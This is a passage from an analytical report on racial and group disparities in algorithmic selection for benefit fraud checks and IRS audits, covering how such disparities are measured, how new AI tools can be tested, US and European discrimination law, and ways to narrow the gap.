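| Age 55–65 | Age 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Age 66 and over | Age 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
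| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The striking figure for people aged 66 and over is unreliable because they made up only 0.1 percent of the requests. People of that age can usually get Universal Credit only in special cases, such as through a younger partner.

Whether a gap is "notable" can depend on the comparison group. The youngest claimants were referred 1.67 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, well outside the range. Their ratio to those aged 45 to 54 would be 1.67/1.35, or 1.24, just inside it.

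### Is the nationality result inconsistent?

DWP regards the two ratios as consistent if they point the same way. If the model refers a group more often and staff also confirm fraud more often among those referrals, DWP takes this as evidence that the referral rate reflects how common fraud is in the group. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but staff confirmed fraud at about the same rate in both groups' referrals (a ratio of 0.97, not significantly different from 1). DWP listed this among the inconsistencies that justified retraining the model.

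This reading mistakes the confirmation rate, which is the share of *referred* requests that staff find fraudulent, for the share of all the group's requests that staff find fraudulent. Suppose the model refers 100 of 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 227 of 1,000 from non-UK nationals, and staff confirm fraud in 30 percent of the first group's referrals and about 29 percent of the second's. They would confirm 30 frauds by UK nationals and about 66 by non-UK nationals. Confirmed frauds would rise almost in proportion to referrals, as one would expect if the model applied the same standard to a group with more risky requests.

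Under the outcome test, equal confirmation rates are therefore not a sign of a fault. A low confirmation rate is worrying, so DWP was right to flag claimants aged 55 to 65. The model referred them 2.8 times as often, but their referrals proved correct only 0.58 times as often.

But two results that passed DWP's rule deserve more suspicion than the nationality result. Referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people. If 30 percent of single people's referrals were correct, the same invented figure as before, 77 of every 83 couples referred would have done nothing wrong. Referrals of claimants who reported an illness were correct about half as often as referrals of those who did not. In both cases the model may be referring people on weaker evidence. DWP called the results consistent because the model also referred these groups less often, so the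 ratios for referral and for correctness were both below 1.

The nationality gap can still do harm when confirmation rates are equal. In the example, 70 UK nationals and about 161 non-UK nationals with legitimate requests would face a referral. Honest non-UK nationals would be more than twice as likely to have their requests held up, whatever the true confirmation rate. Dutch students faced the same kind of burden from fruitless visits. Neither of DWP's two measures directly shows this burden on honest claimants.

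The confirmation rate also depends on staff decisions. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral, so if staff wrongly refuse more requests from non-UK nationals, the model will look more accurate for that group than it is. DWP guards against this by not telling staff the risk score or that the model made the referral. It also sends them a random sample of low-risk requests. Breaking down the results from that sample by group could show how much fraud the model misses in each. The published assessment uses the sample only to judge the model as a whole, and found it 2.9 times as effective as random selection.

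### DWP's defense

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model while retraining it. It argued that the alternative, asking every claimant for full evidence before paying an advance, would burden everyone. A person makes every decision to refuse an advance, and refused applicants can apply again. Approved requests that the model had referred took a median of one day longer than approved requests that no fraud control had stopped. DWP also warned that fraudsters misstate their circumstances, so a high ratio for a group does not mean that its real members commit more fraud.

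The short delay limits the harm to honest claimants whose requests staff approve. The other arguments are weaker as evidence about race. People made the final choices at DUO too, and most of the disparity arose from those choices. DWP's staff have less information about a case's risk than DUO's did, which is a safeguard, but its effect on ethnic groups is unknown. The assessment measured one protected characteristic fully and nationality in part, so its conclusion about discrimination can't extend to ethnic groups whose referral rates nobody has compared.

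### What each method requires and misses

| Method | What it requires | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group totals | An outside body with records of origin, and permission to match them | The actual gap at each stage of selection | Groups that the records do not distinguish |
| Optional questions | Enough answers, including from the people selected | Gaps by the ethnicity people report | Everything, if too few people answer |
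| Clustering | Only the agency's own files | Which kinds of people the algorithm selects most | Who they are, and unequal treatment of people with the same recorded details |

Group totals were the clearest evidence in these cases. They covered every recipient, so there was no sampling error, and they did not depend on the assumptions behind the weighted and linear estimators. But they measured country of birth, not race. A Black student whose parents were both born in the Netherlands counted as Dutch in origin, as did all other grandchildren of migrants. The "non-European" group also combined students from very different backgrounds. If DUO treated some of them worse than others, the totals would show only the average.

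Totals are also less flexible than individual records. The auditors had to decide in advance which combinations of characteristics to request, and they asked for 1,401 groups across the different years. These included the figures needed to compare students in the same risk category. Adjusting for another characteristic, such as floor area per resident, would have required a new request, and the privacy rules would have hidden small groups.

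An agency could combine the methods by running clustering regularly, since it takes few resources, and asking a statistics office for the ethnic makeup of any group with an unusually high selection rate. The office would also have to supply totals for the later stages, including human review, because clusters built from an algorithm's scores can't reveal a disparity that staff create afterward.

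## Testing the AI tools that now help choose audits

The IRS has replaced the scoring model behind most of the 2014 EITC audits, so the size of today's racial gap depends partly on newer tools. The agency is adding these tools while short of staff. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its headcount has barely changed since, according to Heckman (2026), *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*.

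### What the IRS uses now

The agency's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Better record-keeping explains part of the increase, because 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but entered the inventory only in 2023 or later.

Of the 126 uses, 43 (34 percent) concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of them, software produces a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation. Four more uses, which the IRS files under efficiency, rank work such as tax returns by priority, and counting them raises the share to 37 percent.

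The public can see only part of this list. The IRS marked 65 of the 126 uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, and a supplement by GAO (2026) describes 57.

Even the internal inventory left out contractors' tools that gather online information for criminal tax cases and the AI that the company ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities. The IRS has since started to add the ID.me AI.

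One entry covers a tool the IRS built to help choose returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to select returns for ordinary audits. GAO thought each use needed its own entry, but IRS officials disagreed because the goals were similar. Each use has to be tested separately for racial disparity, because the same model can produce a different gap when it ranks different taxpayers or uses a different cutoff.

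The Star-Telegram reports that the IRS paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for selecting cases, though it is unclear whether the work will continue. According to an IRS document, the agency was already using about 700 methods to find valuable cases, so testing one model for racial disparities covers only part of the system.

### What the inspector general found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS itself. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reviewed models for corporations, large partnerships and individuals. Two of them handle individual returns:

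- The classification model does not choose whom to audit. An older formula, the one that compares a return with what is normal, selects the returns, and the model then names the three items on each that most need checking. Examiners can drop these or add others.
- The selection model gives each return an overall risk score. In a pilot, it found more tax per hour of audit work but also led to more audits that changed nothing. By May 2025 the IRS had not decided whether to use it.

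The classification model learns from nearly all individual returns filed for the year rather than from past audits, which protects it from mistakes in old audit results. It estimates each line from the others and assigns more risk to lines where the taxpayer reported something very different. But an unusual return isn't necessarily wrong, and if a group's work or family arrangements are less common, the model may assign more risk to its correct returns.

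The IRS tested these models before using them but had no process for checking later whether they worked better than the old methods. TIGTA judged performance mainly by tax found and the no-change rate, neither of which shows who gets audited. Its review also did not cover the machine-learning model that now scores EITC returns in the DDb.

A second TIGTA report, in September 2026, looked at how the IRS manages AI risks. By then the agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that TIGTA found testing documents for only one of five cases. IRS staff said they had checked the data in these cases but had not made documentation a priority. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact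 uses already in operation as of November 2026.

The IRS's AI policy counts a tool as high-impact if it "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit," Money reports. The policy, which the IRS (2026) adopted in February, requires a team of in-house experts to review the safeguards on such tools before a manager accepts the risk. Pilot programs can skip some safeguards with special certification, and Treasury can grant waivers.

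### The records a test needs

Outside researchers needed years of work with Treasury staff to measure the racial gap in audits for 2014. The IRS could test a new model much faster if it saved the right records from the start.

| Record | Why testers need it |
|---|---|
| Every return the tool scored, including those nobody audited | To calculate rates for each group |
| The score, the model version and the date | The classification model runs about six times for each tax year, and its results can change |
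| The cutoff and the number of audits available | To tell a low score from a lack of staff |
| The inputs as they stood when the tool scored the return | To rerun the model, or a different one, on the same information |
| What staff decided, and why | To separate the software's effect from theirs |
| Names and addresses, held by a separate team | To estimate race without showing it to the people who choose audits |

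To estimate race and set bounds on the racial gap in selection, testers need the full list of scored returns, the selection decisions, and the taxpayers' names and addresses. They can test a vendor's product whose code is secret, because the method doesn't require knowing how the model works. For each new tool, they need to check again that the two average covariances are positive, because the tool may use information that is related to race in a different way.

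Testers run the model on returns from research audits so they can compare taxpayers who made the same errors. The model will seem more accurate than it is if it was trained on those returns, or if the saved inputs include anything the IRS learned later, such as a corrected wage record.

Counterfactual selection, which tests who would be audited under different selection rules, needs the most data. With saved scores alone, testers can see who would be selected if the IRS audited more or fewer people. To test a different objective, they need the model's inputs and the research auditors' findings to train another model and rank the same returns again.

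### Retraining on past audits

TIGTA advised the IRS to use the results of completed audits to improve its models, for example by no longer recommending items that rarely lead to a change. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing. Using these results should help the models predict the results of the kinds of audits the IRS already conducts, but it brings back the selective labels problem.

Suppose 20 percent of returns are wrong among both type X and type Y filers. The IRS audits 400 type X filers and 50 type Y filers, and records a change for everyone whose return is wrong. Among the audited filers whose returns are correct, 30 percent of type X and 10 percent of type Y don't reply, and the IRS records a change for them too.

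| | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 400 | 50 |
| Real errors | 80 | 10 |
| Correct returns with no reply | 96 | 4 |
| Recorded changes | 176 (44%) | 14 (28%) |

A model trained on these records will rate type X as much riskier. If the IRS then audits only type X, 44 percent of the audits will again end in a change, as predicted, so the model will look accurate. The IRS will have no new type Y audits to show otherwise. If Black taxpayers file more type X returns, their audit rate will rise even though the two types are equally likely to be wrong.

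The IRS can reduce this problem by recording missing replies separately from confirmed errors and by including random audits in the training data. A shrinking workforce also makes retraining harder. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits, they may not have enough results to train new models reliably or to update old ones after tax laws change.

### Why random audits must continue

Only random audits show how many errors the IRS's selection methods miss and whose returns contain them. Testers also need enough of these audits to keep random error small. The IRS's random research audits for 2010 to 2014 averaged about 14,400 a year. If the IRS did only a quarter as many, the random error in every comparison based on one year's sample would double.

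Random audits cost revenue because they take examiners away from more promising returns. Research audits made up about 2 percent of all audits for 2014. If each had replaced an average operational audit and recovered nothing, the IRS would have lost about 2 percent of the tax its audits found. The real loss could be smaller, since random audits recover some tax and would replace the least promising operational audits. It could also be larger, since a line-by-line audit takes much more staff time than an audit by mail. Random audits also burden taxpayers who filed correctly.

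Henderson and colleagues, whose simulations showed how badly targeted audits alone estimate unpaid tax, designed a method that does both jobs at once. It works as follows:

1. A model predicts the error on each return.
2. The agency sorts the returns into bins by predicted error.
3. It audits a larger share of the high-error bins, but chooses returns at random within every bin.
4. It gives each audited return a weight equal to the number of returns it represents.

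Suppose a model puts 1,000 returns in a high-risk bin, where the average error is $5,000, and 9,000 in a low-risk bin, where it is $500. An agency that can do 300 audits picks 270 from the high-risk bin and 30 from the low-risk bin. It finds about $1.365 million, 9 percent less than the $1.5 million it would have found by auditing only high-risk returns.

In return, the agency can estimate errors across all returns. Each low-risk audit represents 300 returns, and weighting the results accordingly gives an average error of $950, compared with $4,550 for a simple average of the 300 audits. Without the 30 low-risk audits, the agency would have no audit results for the low-risk returns, which contain $4.5 million of the $9.5 million in errors. But an estimate based on 30 audits is imprecise, and a larger random share would cost more revenue.

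Henderson and colleagues tested their method on the IRS's research audits and found that it collected about as much tax as standard approaches while keeping the population estimate unbiased. If the agency also had probabilities for each taxpayer's race, it could use the same weights to compare errors by race.

The IRS has begun a pilot that uses AI to choose its research audits. MeriTalk reports that the models used data from 2014 to 2016, and FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the agency had not fully documented the models. A research sample can safely favor returns likely to contain errors if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS records that chance. Without those records, nobody can calculate the weights needed to correct for the uneven selection.

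### When staff and AI agents act after selection

A test of only the model's scores can miss a gap that arises later, as the Dutch home visits showed. For the IRS's classification model, the later decision is which items to examine. TIGTA suggested improving the model by comparing the items it recommends with those examiners pursue. If the IRS added race probabilities to that comparison, it could also see whether examiners depart from the model's recommendations more often for one racial group.

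Removing people from the process does not guarantee fairness either. IRS managers told TIGTA that before the IRS adopted the model, different employees given the same returns chose different items to examine. Software is more consistent, but a mistake in it affects every return of the same kind.

AI may soon influence the outcome of cases as well as their selection. In November 2026 an IRS official, Jim Clifford, described a pilot of an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own. Other models flag returns for possible fraud or identity theft. The agent would then organize the letters, read and summarize what the taxpayer sent, and "build a case" for an employee to decide. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IRS intends to extend the tool to other areas if it works.

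The employee's decision may depend on what the summary leaves out. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) gives the example of a woman who sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer to prove her address. If the summary mentions only "address documents," the employee may never consider the letter. According to the article, Clifford's reported remarks do not make clear whether employees will see the original pages or whether the IRS will keep the summaries.

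This could create racial disparities in EITC audits. A parent who can't rely on birth records may have to use letters from a school, landlord or relative to prove that a child lived at home. If an agent handles these letters less well than standard forms, and Black claimants depend on them more, Black claimants will lose valid credits more often even when they are audited at the same rate as others. Nobody has shown that this happens, but comparing audit rates alone would not detect it.

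Agents could also increase the number of audits. The IRS already flags far more doubtful EITC claims than it can audit. If cheaper casework let the IRS double every group's audit rate, the ratio of Black claimants' rate to that of other claimants would stay the same, but the gap in percentage points would double.

### A test plan for a new model

Suppose the IRS has a new model for choosing EITC returns to audit by mail. For one filing season, the model scores every return while the existing system continues to choose the audits. The testers save the records listed above and decide in advance how large a gap would be unacceptable. Of the 400,000 claims, 100,000 come from Black claimants, and the model selects 10,000 claims in total. These figures are invented.

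1. **Measure the gap in selection.** A separate team estimates race and calculates the weighted and linear gaps, which come to 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points. There is a disparity if the whole range stays above zero after allowing for error in the race data. The testers also run both calculations for the existing system on the same returns, because a comparison with 2014 would mix the effect of the model with changes in the population.

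2. **Compare people with the same errors.** The testers run the model on research audits it has not learned from. If it selects 2 percent of Black claimants with correct returns and 0.8 percent of others with correct returns, honest Black claimants bear more of the burden. This alone does not prove the model is badly built, since the groups' risks may be distributed differently.

3. **Try other models.** Keeping the number of audits fixed, the testers remove inputs and change the objective. The original model would find $50 million with a gap of 2 points. If a version without one birth-record input found $49 million with a gap of 1.2 points, the IRS could remove 40 percent of the gap for 2 percent of the revenue. A large part of the disparity would then be avoidable.

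4. **Follow the cases through the process.** Once staff start acting on the scores in a limited trial, the testers calculate each group's rate at every stage.

| Stage | Black claimants | Other claimants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects the return | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Staff open an audit | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.4 |
| IRS denies the credit | 1.68% | 0.55% | 3.1 |

Here staff audit 60 percent of the Black claimants the model selected and 50 percent of the others, so they add to the disparity. The gap in percentage points doesn't show this, because it falls from 2.0 to 1.4 as staff drop cases from both groups. The testers should calculate each rate among all claimants and then divide. Race probabilities that are accurate for all claimants would be too low among the selected ones, because the model picks more Black claimants than their names and addresses predict. The ratios are still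 approximations, without the guarantee that the bounds provide.

5. **Test the agent separately.** The IRS sends half the taxpayers' replies, chosen at random, through the agent, and employees read the other half themselves. Suppose employees working alone deny the credit to 62 percent of audited Black claimants and 54 percent of others, and with the agent the figures are 70 and 55 percent. The difference has grown from 8 to 15 points, so the agent has widened the gap. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, and the race probabilities are equally imperfect in both.

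6. **Repeat the test after each retraining.** The IRS keeps a set of random audits out of the training data. If the gap in selection grows from one version to the next while the random audits show no change in either group's errors, retraining is a likely cause, and the testers should compare the old and new versions on the same returns.

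## What the law counts as disparate impact

The gap in IRS audit rates is unlawful discrimination only if a law that binds the IRS forbids the kind of conduct that produced it. To win a claim of disparate treatment, a person has to prove that someone acted because of race. In some areas of US law, a person can instead claim disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent but lets the defendant try to justify the practice.

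### A test in three steps

The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs*, the 1971 case about a diploma requirement that excluded many Black workers. Congress wrote the test for employment cases into law in 1991. It usually runs as follows:

1. The person bringing the claim shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The body using the practice shows that it serves a legitimate need.
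3. The person bringing the claim can still win by showing that a different practice would meet the same need with a smaller disparity.

Lawyers can't bring this kind of claim over IRS audits, for reasons explained later, but the test is a good way to sort the evidence.

In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court required a robust causal link between a specific policy and the disparity, so a raw difference in audit rates isn't enough. The stronger evidence is that the Dependent Database accounts for a large share of the gap among EITC claimants, and that the gap reversed in simulations that used a different objective. The evidence that missing birth records contribute to the gap is weaker, because the way the software uses them is confidential.

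The IRS could defend its practice by citing the high rate of improper EITC payments, the low cost of audits by mail, and Black claimants' more frequent errors about children. The racial gap in audit rates among taxpayers with the same errors weakens this defense but doesn't defeat it, since a rule can serve a real need and still treat people with equal errors unequally. Evidence that the scoring model learned from missing replies would weaken the defense more, because a score that partly predicts who fails to answer a letter resembles the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, which had little to do with job performance.

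The simulations provide the evidence about alternatives. Elzayn and colleagues retrained the credit model without six of its inputs, which narrowed the gap while keeping the same goal, so the retrained model is close to what a court would look for. Targeting total underreporting changes the goal, so the IRS could argue that it is a different policy, not another way to carry out the existing one.

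How much revenue an alternative may give up depends on the wording of the test. The old federal commentary on credit discrimination, reproduced in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, protected a practice if less disparate means could not "reasonably" meet the need "as well." Read strictly, "as well" would rule out an alternative model that found 2 percent less money, however much it narrowed the racial gap, but "reasonably" leaves room for a small loss.

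### Why impact alone would not win a case against the IRS

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds the IRS, but a challenger must prove discriminatory intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate impact alone does not violate the guarantee. A year later, in *Arlington Heights*, it described the kinds of evidence that can show intent, including the size of the impact, the history of a decision and departures from normal procedure.

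In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that proving intentional discrimination requires showing that officials chose a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that standard, IRS leaders who learned of the audit gap in 2023 and kept the same rules for other reasons would not have intended to discriminate.

Civil rights statutes go further than the Constitution in some areas, but each covers only certain bodies.

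| Law | Whom it binds | Is impact alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Governments, including the IRS | No |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Recipients of federal money | Not under the statute, though agency rules long allowed it |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employers | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Sellers, landlords and home lenders, among others | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Not under the current regulation, which is being challenged in court |

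Title VI forbids racial discrimination in any program that receives federal financial assistance, but it does not cover programs that a federal agency runs itself. A legal clinic that takes an IRS grant has to comply with Title VI, while the IRS's audits of that clinic's clients fall outside it. In 1978 Congress extended a similar ban on disability discrimination to federal agencies' own programs, but it did not do the same for race.

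Tax procedure adds another obstacle. Federal law generally bars lawsuits to stop the IRS from assessing or collecting a tax, so most taxpayers can only contest the resulting tax bill. Under its 1974 decision in *Greenberg's Express*, the Tax Court normally does not ask why the IRS issued the bill. It makes a narrow exception for substantial evidence of unconstitutional conduct, which in discrimination cases again requires intent.

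No general federal statute appears to forbid an unintended racial gap in IRS audits. The duty to look for such a gap came from a presidential order.

### US policy from 2021 to 2026

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2021 Executive Order 13985, which had prompted the audit research.

In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. All agencies must give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes such liability, and the Attorney General must begin repealing the regulations under Title VI. A president can't repeal a statute, so people can still sue employers under Title VII for unjustified disparate impacts.

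The Department of Justice (2025) changed its Title VI regulation in December 2025. Since 1966 the regulation had barred recipients of the department's funding from using methods that had the effect of discriminating. The change took effect immediately, without a period for public comment.

Other departments followed. The Commerce Department's April rule relied on the Justice Department's reasoning (Federal Register, 2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued its version in June, and HR Dive reported one from the Labor Department in July. The Department of Health and Human Services made the same change on July 24, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

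None of these rules changed the law on IRS audits, which Title VI never covered. They matter more for state benefit agencies that receive federal money and use algorithms to choose which claims to check. A federal department could once act against such an agency over an unjustified racial gap, but under the new rules it needs evidence of intent.

### The arguments over disparate-impact liability

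The administration's main legal argument concerns the text of Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated it as settled that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Court also ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations, though it assumed without deciding that those regulations were valid. The Justice Department concluded that an agency has no power to ban conduct that the statute permits.

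The constitutional argument is that liability for outcomes pushes organizations to manage outcomes by race. A recipient of federal money might not know about a racial gap until it investigated. It would then have to consider race to remove the gap, which could itself be unlawful. The department added that racial categories are often arbitrary and that compliance is expensive.

Supporters of disparate-impact rules reply that intent is hard to prove and that an unjustified barrier does harm whatever its purpose. In July 2026, 60 civil rights and education groups jointly protested the Education Department's repeal (National Center for Youth Law, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule*, 2026). Commenters on a similar change to the credit rules argued that the doctrine matters more as organizations hand decisions to complex AI systems. Software has no motive to uncover,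 and its developers may never have thought about race.

Trump's order overstates the doctrine when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ in certain circumstances. Under the three-step test, a difference in outcomes only begins the inquiry, and the defendant wins if it has a good reason for the practice and nobody can show a better alternative. The order's concern about racial balancing is better founded, because an organization that fears a lawsuit may adjust its numbers instead of examining its practice. The Supreme Court raised the same concern in *Inclusive Communities*, which is partly why it required a causal link between the practice and the disparity.

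This worry is weaker for audits. The IRS can drop an input that adds little to a model's accuracy, or record missing replies separately from errors, without knowing any taxpayer's race when it selects returns.

Measuring a gap also remains lawful and sometimes useful under the new policy. The Justice Department kept a provision that recipients should have racial data available, and it accepts that the data can help prove intentional discrimination. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes a tension between the new policy and the Attorney General's July 2025 recommendation that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

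### Federal guidance on AI

In March 2024, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to assess how their important AI systems affected fairness and to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025.

The IRS policy that applies M-25-21 still requires testing before a high-impact tool goes into use, monitoring for adverse impacts, human oversight and a way to appeal. It also requires an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data quality, potential impacts, costs and independent review. The list does not include differences between racial groups. Staff could report a racial gap in audit rates under "potential impacts," but the list does not require them to calculate one.

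Managers can also conclude that a tool used in audit selection is not high-impact. The final test is whether the software's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. That would be hard to deny for the automated selection of EITC returns, but easier to deny where examiners choose among the software's suggestions. A manager who reaches this conclusion must record the reasons, and a senior IRS board makes the final decision.

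### Estimated race as evidence: the Ally case

The largest legal test of estimated race involved car loans. Federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, except on mortgage applications. A regulator investigating car lenders therefore lacks records of race, as does a researcher studying audits.

Ally, a large US car lender, let dealers add to the interest rate it set and keep part of the extra. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department used BISG to estimate borrowers' race. They concluded that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid dealer markups about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher than white borrowers. In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties. According to Xin and colleagues, similar cases followed from 2014 to 2016, along with controversy over whether estimated race could justify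 such consequences.

Critics argued that BISG made two different errors, counting too many borrowers as minorities and exaggerating the price gap. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 Black borrowers each paid $300 more than everyone else, a total of $3 million. A method labels all of them as Black, along with 4,000 white borrowers who paid nothing extra. The average overcharge in the labeled group falls to $214, but the total is still $3 million. If the government divides that money equally among the labeled group, each white borrower in it receives $214 they aren't owed and each Black borrower receives $86 too little.

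Overcounting would inflate the total only if the mislabeled borrowers had also paid more, for example because they lived near expensive dealers. The mortgage studies that found exaggerated gaps support the critics' other point, but Xin and colleagues also cite research in which estimated race understated disparities.

The IRS researchers could check their estimates against reported race. They also did not have to decide which individuals to compensate, the task race probabilities are least suited to.

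### The credit rules now in force

In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit regulation. It reasoned in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that a statute supports disparate impact claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions, and that the credit statute has no such language. Opponents, who sent most of the roughly 64,500 comments, relied partly on an instruction in a 1976 Senate report that courts follow *Griggs* in credit cases. The bureau gave the statute's text more weight than its legislative history.

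Since July 21, 2026, the CFPB's regulation, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, has included the sentence "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies." The effects test is another name for disparate impact. Lenders still may not use a neutral criterion, such as a neighborhood, as a deliberate stand-in for race.

A "proxy" of that kind differs from BISG, which investigators use to detect a gap after the fact. Some commenters asked the bureau to clarify whether lenders may lawfully use such estimates to check their own lending. The regulation still refers to self-tests, for which lenders may collect information they otherwise couldn't. But a lender has less reason to look for an unintended gap if the bureau no longer treats it as a violation.

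Fair housing groups and two firms that test lending models sued in May 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). NCLC notes that borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans in some states.

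### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must disprove it.

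In *D.H. v. Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights relied on statistics showing that schools placed Roma children in special education far more often than other children. It found discrimination without proof that officials had intended it.

The directive covers public bodies as well as private ones, but only in listed areas, such as employment, education and social protection. Benefit checks fit this list more easily than tax audits. The Dutch decision on student grants was based on data protection law instead.

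Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar ban on indirect discrimination, and it covers public bodies carrying out public functions. British taxpayers can therefore, in principle, challenge a selection rule for its effects, which American taxpayers can't.

The act also imposes a public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. They must investigate and consider the issue, but the duty does not require equal outcomes. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret as an excuse. The same reasoning could cause difficulty for any public body that does not test for racial bias, such as the British benefits department,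 which did not test its model for advances.

Testing for ethnic disparities requires data on racial or ethnic origin, which the GDPR treats as sensitive and forbids organizations to process unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act originally created an exception only for providers of high-risk AI systems who needed such data to find and correct bias.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened that exception. The provision now in force is Article 4a of the AI Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that it also extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Deployers are the organizations that use a system, such as a tax agency that buys one. For providers of high-risk systems, the conditions include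 the following:

- The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The organization must limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

EU data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported.

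The extension matters particularly for tax agencies, because the original exception probably would not have helped them test their audit software. The AI Act lists systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but its preamble indicates that tax authorities' administrative tools generally do not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

Article 4a permits an agency to use data on ethnicity, but the agency would still need a source for it, such as a national statistics office. The article covers only AI, so it may not apply to a scoring formula written by people, like the Dutch one. Under the deletion rule, the agency may also have to obtain the data again to repeat a test after each retraining.

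## Ways to reduce the gap and what has been tried

No general US law appears to require the IRS to close an unintended racial gap in audits, but the agency could narrow it by looking for different errors, rebuilding its models, auditing fewer people by mail or helping taxpayers avoid mistakes before they file. These remedies differ in the examiner time they require, the unpaid tax they leave uncollected and the legal risk they carry.

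### Looking for all unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues recommend that the IRS choose at least some audits based on total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits. In their simulations, this approach reversed the racial gap among EITC claimants because non-Black claimants were overrepresented among those hiding the most business income.

The drawback is cost, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income (over $25,000 in gross receipts) cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. These figures cover only the pay of employees who worked directly on the case, not appeals, court cases or overhead. The table compares the two simulated prediction rules at the actual number of audits. The higher cost estimate uses the hours examiners spend on research audits, which cover almost everything on a return.

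| | Credit overclaims | Total underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Audited returns with substantial business income | 3% | 93% |
| Examination cost, ordinary audits | $13 million | $134 million |
| Examination cost, research-audit hours | $113 million | $408 million |
| Tax found | $2.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

Switching to selecting audits by total underreporting would increase the tax found by about $1.8 billion and cost an extra $121 million, or $295 million on the higher estimate. That is roughly $6 to $15 in tax for each extra dollar spent on examiners, which is a good return if Congress pays for them.

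Switching from the credit rule to the total-underreporting rule looks worse on a fixed budget. Audits chosen by the credit rule found about $177 in tax per dollar of examination cost, and those chosen by the total-underreporting rule found about $31 (or $20 and $10 on the higher cost estimate). With $13 million to spend, the IRS could do about a tenth as many audits under the total-underreporting rule and would probably find less tax.

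Elzayn and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they subtracted the cost of each audit from the tax it would find, but this doesn't show which audits would find the most tax on a fixed budget. Suppose a business return has a $10,000 error and costs $370 to audit, while a simple credit claim has a $5,000 error and costs $23 to audit. The business return still ranks first after subtracting costs, but for $370 the IRS could audit 16 such credit claims and find $80,000.

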